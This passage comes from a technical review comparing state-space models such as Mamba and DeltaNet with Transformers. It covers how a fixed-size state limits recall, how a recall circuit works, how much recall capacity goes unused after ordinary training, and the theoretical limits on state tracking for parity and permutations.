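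The specialists nonetheless matter well beyond the start of a text. In a retrieval test, the largest Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 models had to recall a fact hidden in 1,024 tokens of text. Both succeeded in all 30 trials, but in none after the start specialists were silenced. Silencing one random set of the same size caused no failures. When a stricter control silenced other units with large gate activations, Mamba-2 still succeeded every time but Mamba-1 failed every time, so the specialists are not the only set of units critical to Mamba-1 for retrieval either.

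These ablations do not prove that Mamba-2 has more than one circuit for text boundaries. Two separate sets of heads could carry out different necessary steps of a single circuit, in which case removing either set would break it. Keeping only one set and silencing the rest, as Bick and colleagues did in the last layers of their pruned models, would help distinguish these cases.

Either way, a match between one set of Mamba-2 heads and a Transformer circuit needs a further check. Jiang and Zhang recommend searching again with a different probe, then ablating the units that only one probe found. They suggest rechecking the work of Sen Sharma and colleagues and of Ali and colleagues, but both groups studied Mamba-1, where the ambiguity appeared only in the retrieval test. Llamba's gather and aggregate heads would be a better place to start, since Llamba is built from Mamba-2 layers.

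## What a fixed-size state cannot hold

Mamba's delta gate suggests that the model clears its state at document boundaries. If so, one benefit would be more room for the next text. An SSM's state has a fixed size, which limits how much it can retain. But trained SSMs recall far less than this limit allows, so the limit explains only part of the gap between SSMs and Transformers.

### Counting the possible pasts

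A state of $S$ numbers with $b$ bits each can take at most $2^{Sb}$ different values. By the counting argument of Jelassi and colleagues, copying at least half of all texts of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ therefore requires

$$Sb \ge L \log_2 V - 1$$

This bound is very loose for real models. The states of Mamba-130M hold 589,824 numbers, or about 9.4 million bits at 16 bits each. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 15.6 bits to store. The bound therefore only rules out copying random texts of more than about 600,000 tokens, nearly 300 times the length of the model's training texts.

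Pythia-160M's cache is much less compact. It uses 18,432 numbers, or nearly 295,000 bits, for each token, although a 15.6-bit code could identify the token. This gives the model a separate record of each token, which attention can retrieve later.

### What early models could copy

The two-layer Transformer that Jelassi and colleagues construct for copying uses the last $n$ tokens to find its place in the text, so it fails only if some sequence of $n$ tokens occurs twice. In a text of $L$ tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of size $V$, the probability of such a repeat is below $L^2/V^n$, which is less than 0.8 per cent for 300 random letters and $n = 5$. The width the Transformer needs grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

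A trained Transformer seems to search in a similar way. When the researchers planted repeated sequences in the strings, accuracy held up for repeats of up to four tokens and fell for repeats of five or more. The model apparently used about five tokens to find its place in the string.

In experiments with models of about 160 million parameters, Transformers learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters from about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba-1 needed. When the training strings had at most 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the test strings were longer than that. The best Transformer, which used a special position encoding, was still nearly perfect at 1,000 letters. Transformers with the common rotary encoding did much worse on long strings.

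The counting bound cannot explain this failure, since a thousand random letters would fit into 147 numbers of 32 bits each. Mamba had learned a way of copying that worked only at the lengths it was trained on.

A second task separates memory from other difficulties. The model reads a string and a short sequence from it, and must output what followed that sequence. If the sequence came after the string, Mamba did poorly on strings longer than those in training. If it came first, Mamba was perfect at every length tested, since it could store the short sequence and ignore everything that didn't match. (The large pretrained Mamba-2 models that Yarden and colleagues tested did not manage this reliably, even though they knew in advance which phone number to look for.)

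Among pretrained models, the smallest Pythia, with 410 million parameters, copied ordinary text better than the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion. Shuffling the words, which makes the text harder to compress, reduced Mamba's copying accuracy more than Pythia's, and the largest Mamba's accuracy fell to zero at 300 tokens. The smallest Pythia also did better than the largest Mamba at looking up numbers in phone books of 70 or more entries. Yet the Mamba models predicted ordinary text slightly better than Pythia models of the same size. These comparisons date from early 2024 and concern the first Mamba models, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

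### When the answer is a single word

Wen and colleagues prove a limit for one-token answers that is less obvious than the one for copying. They illustrate how it arises with the task of deciding whether a graph is a tree.

A string of zeros and ones can be drawn as a graph with a point for each digit and two hubs, one for the zeros and one for the ones. A line connects each point to the hub for its digit, and one extra line connects the points of two neighbouring digits. The extra line joins the two halves of the graph into a tree if those digits differ, and forms a loop with their shared hub if they are the same.

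The added line could refer to any pair of neighbouring digits. If a recurrent model reads that line last, its state must already record whether the digits in each pair differ, which is almost as much information as the string itself.

In experiments, small Mamba models became much less accurate as the graphs grew from 16 to 64 points, even when they wrote out intermediate steps. With one Transformer layer added, they did about as well as Transformers.

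Wen and colleagues also tested three language models with about 1.3 billion parameters: the Transformer Phi-1.5 and two models distilled from it, a pure Mamba model and a hybrid with four attention layers. They chose 350 questions that all three could answer from two relevant paragraphs, then mixed in up to six irrelevant ones. The pure Mamba model lost the most accuracy, and the hybrid lost clearly less. When the relevant paragraphs always came last, the accuracy of all three models stayed stable. Mamba therefore had difficulty keeping details that only the question showed to be important, rather than difficulty with the length of the prompt.

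### A recall circuit in one layer

These proofs don't show how a trained Mamba uses its state. Koren and colleagues worked this out for associative recall. When they stripped down a one-layer Mamba and retrained it on 16 key-value pairs, a recurrence without decay and a convolution two positions wide were enough for perfect recall. Without the convolution, the model could still identify which values had appeared but not which one belonged to the key, so its accuracy was only 6 per cent, or one in 16.

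What remains is simple enough to follow by hand. The input projection makes two copies of each token's vector, and the convolution delays one of them by a position. At position $s$ the layer therefore has both the previous token, $k_s$, and the current one, $v_s$. It multiplies them into a table and adds the table to the state:

$$H_t = \sum_{s \le t} v_s\, k_s^{\top}$$

To answer a query $q_t$, the layer multiplies the state by the query's vector:

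$$H_t\, q_t = \sum_{s \le t} v_s\,(k_s \cdot q_t)$$

In the sequence "A 2 C 3 F 9 C", the layer stores 2 under A, C under 2, 3 under C, and so on. If every token has its own dimension, the dot product of the final C with the stored key C is 1 and with every other key is 0, so the layer returns exactly 3.

Because its convolution covers only two positions, this circuit has to write the pair at the value's position, unlike the Mamba models with the off-by-one motif.

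### Compressed keys and a hash table

Giving every token its own dimension is wasteful, because with 1,024 tokens the table would have more than a million entries, nearly all of them zero. Koren and colleagues therefore compress the tokens, using $D$ numbers for each value and $N$ for each key.

As in superposition, this works because random vectors are almost perpendicular. The dot product of two random unit vectors in $N$ dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt{N}$ in size, or 0.25 for $N = 16$. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the number of dimensions needed to keep all such products below a given size grows only with the logarithm of the number of vectors.

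Koren and colleagues compare the result to a hash table, a data structure that turns each key into a short code and uses the code to find the value. In Mamba, the compressed key is the code. But unlike a hash table, which puts each item in a particular slot, Mamba spreads every key-value pair over the whole state, so reading one value also picks up a little of all the others.

They looked for this circuit in the weights of trained linear models. Individual matrices are hard to interpret because one can rotate the vectors in one matrix and undo the rotation in the next without changing the output. They avoided this problem by multiplying the matrices along each path through the layer. One product determines which stored tokens a query matches, and the other determines what the layer returns. As expected for this circuit, queries matched only the earlier token of each stored pair, and the layer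 returned only the later one.

The state looked random. After the researchers translated both its rows and columns back into tokens, the result was a table with marks at the key-value pairs. Translating the values alone would have been enough if each key had its own column, as in an earlier theoretical construction by Huang and colleagues.

This is stronger evidence than a probe or a similarity score because these two products fully determine the linear model's output. But it covers only models with almost all their components removed.

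The trained models also improved on the hand-built circuit. They put keys in one set of directions and values in a perpendicular set, which let them ignore useless pairs such as "C stored under 2" and removed about half of the interference.

### How many pairs fit

The interference determines how often recall succeeds. Take $D = 64$ and $N = 16$. For any wrong answer, an unrelated pair adds noise of about $1/\sqrt{16} \times 1/\sqrt{64} = 1/32$ to its score. The noise from $N_f$ pairs has random signs, so it grows with $\sqrt{N_f}$. The right pair adds some noise too, because its value slightly resembles other tokens. The total variance is

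$$\sigma^2 = \frac{N_f}{ND} + \frac{1}{D} = \frac{N_f + N}{ND}$$

The right answer scores about 1, and it has to beat the highest of the $V - 1$ wrong scores, which is usually near $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln V}$. The probability of success is therefore approximately

$$p = \Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{N_f + N}} - \sqrt{2 \ln V}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. For a vocabulary of 1,024 and 16 pairs, the first square root is 5.66 and the second 3.72. The difference of 1.93 gives a probability of 97 per cent.

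If the text contains many queries, random filler between them adds more pairs, so $\tfrac{5}{4}N_f$ replaces $N_f$. The full Mamba layer, with its gates and nonlinear functions, fits the same curve with about half that number. Koren and colleagues chose this factor of about one half to match the data. The table shows the formula's result in each case.

| Pairs in the text | Linear, one query | Linear, many queries | Full Mamba, many queries |
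|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 97% | 95% | 99% |
| 32 | 81% | 71% | 95% |
| 64 | 44% | 32% | 71% |

Accuracy falls gradually as the state stores more pairs. Doubling both $N$ and the number of pairs leaves accuracy unchanged, so the state has to grow in proportion to the number of pairs to maintain the same accuracy. Vocabulary size matters less. Increasing it from 1,024 to 50,000 tokens lowers the accuracy in the first row from 97 to 84 per cent.

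Koren and colleagues measured accuracies that follow these curves closely. They derived the law for the simplified linear model, so the full model's agreement with it is an empirical finding. Because they wanted to know what a model can store, they report the best of several training runs, and a typical run may do worse. With vocabularies of up to 50,000 and texts of up to 4,000 tokens, accuracy fell somewhat faster than the law predicts as the vocabulary grew.

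Koren and colleagues also prove that any recurrent model needs a state proportional to $N_f \log V$. They call Mamba's circuit essentially optimal because it has the same proportionality, but the constant factor is large. The state in this example has 2,048 numbers because the layer keeps both copies of each token. At 16 bits each, these numbers take up 32,768 bits, while sixteen pairs with 512 possible keys and 512 possible values contain only 288 bits. The circuit uses less than 1 per cent of the space that the counting argument allows, but in return it can find a value with one multiplication.

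### More layers, more heads and repeated keys

Adding layers helps by adding state. On the task with many queries, one layer with $N = 12$, two with $N = 6$, three with $N = 4$ and four with $N = 3$ all reached about 38 per cent. Splitting a layer into heads, as Mamba-2 does, does not help if the heads share their keys and queries. Heads with separate keys and queries recalled more but needed more parameters.

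Depth matters when a key appears more than once with different values and the model has to return the latest. A single linear layer adds all the values under the same key, and it did no better than picking one at random. With two layers, the first can read out the old value, and the second can store the difference between the new value and the old.

Koren and colleagues also tested pretrained Mamba-2 models, with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters, on lists that pair random eight-letter keys with five-digit numbers. Recall declined as the lists grew, and the largest model recalled the most. These results agree with the law only in direction, since recall did not consistently increase with size among the smaller models. It remains unknown whether the circuit exists in language models.

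### Capacity that ordinary training leaves unused

*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether the state is too small. It studies linear attention and several related recurrent layers, including DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention. Mamba is not among them, but they all store key-value products in a fixed-size state.

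On associative recall with 8,192 tokens, a layer with $S$ numbers in its state could recall about $S/32$ pairs. The number of parameters and the arrangement of heads made little difference. With 32,768 tokens, the layer could recall about $S/36$ pairs. Lindqvist and Orvieto used this to predict that a single layer from their language models of about 340 million parameters could learn to recall about 3,600 pairs. They then trained single layers on texts of 16,000 tokens with 4,096 pairs. The DeltaNet layer recalled 3,442 pairs and the plain linear attention layer recalled 3,018.

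Language models with the same layers fall far short of this. After ordinary training on 15 billion tokens, a Transformer could copy text from its context, but a comparable recurrent model could not do so reliably. After further training on copying, the recurrent model could reproduce long passages accurately. Its state was therefore large enough for texts of this length, but the model had not learned to use it during ordinary training.

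One reason may be that ordinary text gives models little practice at recall. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that only 1.7 per cent of tokens complete a rare two-token sequence that has already appeared in the same text. (*Zoology*, the 2023 study that introduced the measure, found 6.4 per cent with different text and a different tokenizer.) On these tokens, the recurrent models' loss was 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than the Transformer's. On all other tokens, the difference was between −0.02 and +0.04 nats.

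Averaged over the whole text, the recall gap adds at most 0.004 nats to a loss of more than 2. A Transformer and a recurrent model can therefore have nearly the same perplexity and still differ greatly at retrieving information from the context. The training loss also provides little signal for closing the gap.

### Where the gap appears

Poor exact recall is a serious weakness in SSMs even though most text rarely requires it, because many of the tasks people want long contexts for do. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that recurrent models' loss exceeded the Transformer's by the most where a rare token reappeared at least 512 tokens later, after the same preceding token. The gap there was 0.52 to 0.85 nats, so the recurrent models typically gave the right token about half the probability that the Transformer did. When a different token came before it, the gap was only 0.02 to 0.20 nats.

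The Transformer's advantage is thus mainly in finding an exact match far back in the text, and this also affects benchmark scores. In one test, an answer in TriviaQA's supporting text was replaced with a new one. When the prompt asked the original question, the Transformer gave the new answer 16.4 per cent of the time and Kimi Delta Attention 14.4 per cent. When the prompt instead repeated the four words before the answer, the scores were 73.8 and 60.3 per cent. A question-answering test can therefore miss a difference that appears when the prompt repeats the wording of the text. Tests of extracting information from documents often repeat it, which may be why Lahoti and colleagues found such a large gap between Mamba-2 and a Transformer on FDA.

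Larger models have not closed the gap. In Allen-Zhu's birth-year test, recurrent models with up to 8 billion parameters did worse than Transformers, even though they matched or beat those Transformers on average across standard benchmarks. If anything, the training conditions favoured the recurrent models, which trained on the same number of tokens but took two to three times as many steps. The smaller recurrent models also trained on longer texts.

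But access to every earlier token doesn't guarantee that a model can use the information in them. Allen-Zhu also gave models the birth years of three people, stated that three others were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of one of the others. Guessing among the three years is right a third of the time. No recurrent model reliably did better, and neither did most Transformers. The 8-billion-parameter Transformers reached about 50 per cent, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the text contained 500 unrelated tokens.

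### Ways to narrow it

A larger state would help, but if recall grows only in proportion to the state, an SSM would have to give up the fixed memory that makes it attractive to match a Transformer on texts of any length. For texts of moderate length, adding a few attention layers takes fewer resources, since Bick and colleagues trace the gap to a small number of heads. These layers bring back a cache that grows with the text, but it is much smaller than a full Transformer's.

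Wen and colleagues prove that a search tool could also close the theoretical gap. A recurrent model that writes out its steps and can search its own context with regular expressions (patterns that describe pieces of text) could solve the same broad class of problems as a hybrid. A simpler tool that returns only the token after a given key would not be enough, because it can't find, for example, the five-hundredth token. They present the search tool as theoretical because there was no training data for teaching models to use it this way.

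Lindqvist and Orvieto changed the training while leaving the architecture and the state as they were. In the last fifth of training, they repeated sentences within texts and gave more weight to tokens that are easier to predict from a long context. Together, these changes brought the recurrent models' loss on distant repeated sequences down to the level of an ordinarily trained Transformer, but made their general predictions slightly worse. The same training might also improve a Transformer, so this comparison doesn't show that the architectures are equal. For Kimi Delta Attention, using both methods throughout training improved recall further without further worsening its general predictions.

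## Tracking a state that changes with each token

In state-tracking problems, each token updates a small hidden state, and the model has to report the result. These problems need very little memory but are still hard for language models. One example is the shell game, where a ball is under one of several cups and the player has to track it while someone swaps the cups in pairs. A simpler example is a light that is initially off and has one switch. The light is on if the switch has been pressed an odd number of times. Similarly, the parity of a string of zeros and ones is whether the number of ones is odd or even.

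The order of the changes can matter. If the ball starts under the first of three cups, swapping the cups in positions 1 and 2 and then those in positions 2 and 3 moves it to position 3. Making the same swaps in reverse order moves it to position 2.

In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved that Mamba has much the same limit as a Transformer on the hardest of these problems, even though Mamba has a running state and a Transformer does not. A recurrent network could keep the current arrangement in its state and update it with every swap. Memory capacity isn't the obstacle, since five objects have only 120 arrangements, which take 7 bits to store.

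### Why Mamba shares the Transformer's limit

The proof compares models with circuits, which are idealised networks of simple logic gates. A problem belongs to the class TC0 if circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve it at every input length. The circuits' width may grow polynomially with input length, and their gates may test whether at least a certain number of their inputs are 1. Roughly, TC0 contains the problems that a highly parallel computer can solve in a fixed number of rounds. Earlier work had shown that Transformers can solve only problems in this class.

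Tracking five objects through arbitrary permutations (reorderings) is probably outside TC0. It is as hard as any problem in NC1, a class that allows the number of circuit layers to grow with the logarithm of the input length. Researchers widely believe, but have not proved, that NC1 is larger than TC0. With four objects or fewer, the problem is in TC0.

The proof that Mamba is in TC0 starts by unrolling its update, which turns the state into a sum of the tokens' contributions, each multiplied by all the later $A$'s. Mamba's $A$'s are diagonal matrices, so their product splits into a separate product of numbers for each entry of the state, whereas a product of arbitrary matrices could encode a series of permutations. A TC0 circuit can multiply or add a long list of numbers in a fixed number of rounds. It can therefore compute the output of a Mamba layer without going through the tokens one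 at a time, and the same holds for any fixed number of layers. The proof lets the precision of the numbers grow with the logarithm of the text's length.

Diagonal matrices also give the same product in any order, whereas the result of a series of swaps can depend on their order. A Mamba layer's state can still depend on token order through what each token adds to it and how much of that later decays, but the layer's $A$ matrices cannot act as permutations.

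Merrill and colleagues show that the five-object problem is contained in more familiar tasks, such as following chess moves written as pairs of squares, evaluating code that swaps variables, or tracking who holds which coin after a series of trades. The theorem applies to a single pass through a model whose depth is fixed while its inputs can be any length, so a deeper model may still handle longer inputs.

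The experiments in "The Illusion of State in State-Space Models" are consistent with Transformers and Mamba both being limited to problems in TC0 at a fixed depth. The paper reports the fewest layers each model needed to reach 90 per cent accuracy on three problems with 60 possible states each. A simple recurrent network, which applies a nonlinear function to its state at every token, needed one layer at every sequence length. On the two problems where order matters, Transformers and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew, even though one of these problems is in TC0. The Transformer needed at least as many layers as Mamba and often more, which gave Mamba a modest practical advantage.

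### Parity and a factor of minus one

Parity is inside TC0, but standard Mamba fails at it for a different reason. A single number is enough to track it. Start with $h_0 = 1$, multiply by $-1$ at each one, and leave the number alone at each zero:

$$h_t = a(x_t)\,h_{t-1}, \qquad a(0) = 1, \quad a(1) = -1$$

For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the state becomes $-1$, $-1$, $1$ and $-1$. The final $-1$ means the number of ones is odd.

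Mamba cannot flip the sign this way because its factor $\exp(\Delta_t A)$ always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose it reads a long run of ones, and at each one it halves its state and adds 1. The states are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, approaching 2. Eventually the differences are too small for the computer to represent, and the state is the same whether the number of ones is odd or even. A factor of exactly 1 would let the state count the ones, but the count would grow without limit, and the rest of the model would have to tell odd from even for numbers of any size.

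Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) extend this argument to recurrences with non-diagonal matrices in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales vectors in a particular direction, and the eigenvalues of a diagonal matrix are its diagonal entries. They prove that a linear recurrent network cannot solve parity at every length if all the eigenvalues of its recurrence matrices are positive or zero.

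They fix this by replacing each of Mamba's factors $s$ with $2s - 1$, which expands the range from $[0, 1]$ to $[-1, 1]$ with no extra computation. They trained models on strings of up to 40 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 256. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the change raised Mamba's best score from 0 to 1, while a Transformer scored 0.02.

The sign also has to depend on the token. Older SSM layers can have a fixed factor of $-1$, but they apply it at zeros as well as ones. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) argues that adding such a layer to a model with positive, input-dependent factors therefore isn't enough to compute parity in general, although the combination can handle a string made up entirely of ones.

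Even with negative factors, a real-valued diagonal recurrence cannot count modulo 3. Repeatedly multiplying a state by the same factor can make it alternate between two values but not cycle through three. The modified Mamba scored only 0.24 on modular arithmetic without brackets.

### Rotations and reflections

Mamba-3 can cycle through three values because its state consists of complex numbers. In terms of real numbers, the layer groups the entries of its state into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token. A half turn multiplies the pair by $-1$, which solves parity. If each step rotates the pair by a third of a turn, the pair returns to its starting value after three steps.

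Lahoti and colleagues tested this on the same kinds of task, here with 100 as a perfect score.

| Model | Parity | Arithmetic without brackets | Arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 87.8 |
| Mamba-3 with fixed angles | 1.6 | 20.7 | 2.6 |
| Mamba-3 without rotations | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.9 | 47.8 | 0.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet, eigenvalues from −1 to 1 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 93.5 |

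The Mamba-3 paper describes Mamba-2 as no better than guessing, which is true of two of the tasks but not of arithmetic without brackets. The ablations are clearer, since Mamba-3 loses nearly all its ability to do these tasks when the angles no longer depend on the input.

Rotations of a fixed pair also give the same result in any order, because turning by 30 degrees and then 50 is the same as turning by 50 and then 30. Mamba-3 should therefore be able to count in cycles but not to track arbitrary permutations of five objects at fixed depth. Lahoti and colleagues claim only that it can do the easier kind of state tracking.

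To represent swaps, the update has to mix entries of the state in ways that depend on the token. DeltaNet does this with the matrix

$$A_t = I - \beta_t\, k_t k_t^{\top}$$

where $k_t$ is a key of length one. In the original version, $\beta_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the layer erases of what it has stored under that key. If $\beta_t$ can reach 2, the layer can reverse this content instead of erasing it, which makes $A_t$ a reflection. With $k = (1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, the two extremes give

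$$\beta = 1:\ \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \beta = 2:\ \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The vector $(1, 0, 0)$ represents a ball under the first of three cups. The matrix on the right maps it to $(0, 1, 0)$, as a swap of the first two cups should. The matrix on the left maps it to $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, so we can no longer tell which of those two cups the ball is under.

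When Grazzi and colleagues restricted the task to swaps among five objects, a single DeltaNet layer with the wider eigenvalue range learned it fully, while five layers with the original range worked only slightly beyond the training length. Arbitrary permutations are harder because one that moves five objects can require four swaps, and DeltaNet makes only one reflection per token, which is enough for one swap. When each permutation was a single token, every model's accuracy on whole sequences fell to zero before length 30. Spreading each permutation over four tokens let the five-layer DeltaNet keep working up to about 200 tokens, or 50 permutations. Mamba did poorly in every version of the task, with or without negative eigenvalues.

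Other designs also use non-diagonal transition matrices. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (Fujii and Yamakita, 2026) adds a reflection to Mamba-3 and reports better tracking than standard Mamba-3, including on long series of swaps in a shell game. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) proposes another kind of non-diagonal matrix.

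These changes seem compatible with ordinary language modelling. Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with the wider range. Training was stable, general benchmark scores were similar, and perplexity on code and mathematics improved.

### How trained models keep track

The theorems concern what a model could compute and leave open what trained models do on inputs short enough for them to handle. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained Pythia and GPT-2 models on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects and found two mechanisms for tracking state.

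The first is the associative algorithm. Instead of following the objects step by step, the model combines neighbouring permutations into longer ones. The first layer combines pairs, the next combines those pairs into groups of four, and so on. If $m_t^{(\ell)}$ is the combined permutation at position $t$ after $\ell$ layers, then

$$m_t^{(\ell)} = m_{t-2^{\ell-1}}^{(\ell-1)}\; m_t^{(\ell-1)}$$

with earlier permutations on the left. Seven such layers cover 128 permutations, enough for these sequences, and Pythia-160M has 12. Sequences twice as long need one more layer, which is consistent with the limit on models of fixed depth.

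The second mechanism, the parity-associative algorithm, first computes whether the sequence's combined permutation is even or odd, meaning whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to produce. This parity depends only on how many permutations in the sequence are odd, and some early attention heads attend mainly to those. The parity rules out half of the possible arrangements, and the model then finds the right one among the rest with something like the first mechanism.

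To tell the mechanisms apart, Li and colleagues changed the first permutation in a sequence and then restored the original activations up to some position in one layer. In models with the associative algorithm, the number of positions they had to restore to recover the original answer grew exponentially with depth, as the algorithm predicts. In models with the shortcut, restoring fewer positions in the middle layers recovered part of the answer but not its parity. They found no sign of step-by-step tracking. They caution that these patterns are necessary for the proposed algorithms but do not prove that the models use them.

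Changing only the order of the training data could change which mechanism a model learned. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm, while those trained from scratch tended to learn the shortcut. GPT-2 models were split about evenly. Models that learned the associative algorithm usually generalised better to longer sequences. Because the mechanism can vary between training runs, a comparison with Mamba would need several runs of each architecture.

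No one appears to have published a matching study of an SSM. In the closest study, *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained four-layer Transformers and SSMs on parity and on permutations of three objects. A linear probe could read the current state in both. After Jiang removed the one direction that the probe used, a new probe could still read the state. Jiang therefore removed one direction after another, until probes performed near chance or 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone.

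On three-object permutations, removing these directions eliminated 97 per cent of the above-chance accuracy in the Transformer and Mamba-1, and 98 per cent in Mamba-2. Removing the same number of random directions eliminated at most 4 per cent. On parity, the results were similar for the Transformer and Mamba-2, but Mamba-1 lost only 46 per cent on average, with large differences between runs. In one run it lost no accuracy, even though linear probes could no longer recover the parity.

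Both architectures thus usually depend on information about the current state that a linear probe can read. The experiment does not show how they compute this information. Jiang also found that training Mamba-1 without its short convolution lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on three-object permutations and 6.8 on parity. This would fit a mechanism that first combines neighbouring permutations, as in a Transformer. Testing that would require repeating Li and colleagues' patching on Mamba. A DeltaNet with reflections would be a useful contrast, because it could track the objects step by step in one layer.

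### Where the dividing line runs

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) compares architectures on four kinds of task that resemble variable assignments in a program. A variable may keep its first value, take a new value, have an amount added to it, or swap values with another variable. The models had 275 million parameters and trained on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments.

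Gated DeltaNet solved the first three kinds even at 64,000 assignments. It also learned swaps at the training lengths. With negative eigenvalues, it could still solve swaps at up to about ten times those lengths, but without them it failed as soon as sequences were longer than those in training. Transformers did not fully learn swaps even at the training lengths, and they eventually failed on the easier kinds too as sequences grew longer. Hybrids behaved much like Gated DeltaNet.

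It is surprising that models without negative eigenvalues succeed on the third kind, because adding to a variable can make it cycle, as parity does. The explanation may be that the theorem by Grazzi and colleagues assumes exact multiplication. The newer paper constructs a network of this type that uses rounding to tell whether a string has even length. This shows that rounding can get around the theorem's limit, but not that the trained models use it this way.

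A model that can express a solution also doesn't necessarily learn it from ordinary text. The 7-billion-parameter Transformer Olmo-3 and a hybrid version with negative eigenvalues both did no better than chance on swaps. Four commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI did well on the first two kinds of task but fell to chance on the other two once inputs reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

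Training on program traces can help models learn to track state. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) turned permutation tracking into code that prints some of its variables as it runs. Linear recurrent networks with suitable updates learned the task, but Transformers did not. But the linear networks could do worse than nonlinear ones when the text did not fully show some of the state changes.

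Assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ, the theoretical results classify the designs as follows for a fixed number of layers and inputs of any length.

| How the model updates its state | Example | Parity | Permutations of five objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recurrence | Transformer | depends on the numerical precision assumed | no |
| Separate positive factors | Mamba-1, Mamba-2 | no | no |
| Separate factors from −1 to 1 | modified Mamba | yes | no |
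| Rotations of fixed pairs | Mamba-3 | yes | no |
| Reflections | DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues | yes | yes |
| Nonlinear update | LSTM | yes | yes |

Whether a model uses attention or recurrence therefore does not determine whether it can track such a state. Mamba-2 and DeltaNet both carry a fixed-size state forward with a linear update, but only DeltaNet's update can represent a swap. Recurrent models often generalise better than Transformers to longer sequences, but on arbitrary permutations Mamba is more like a Transformer than an LSTM.
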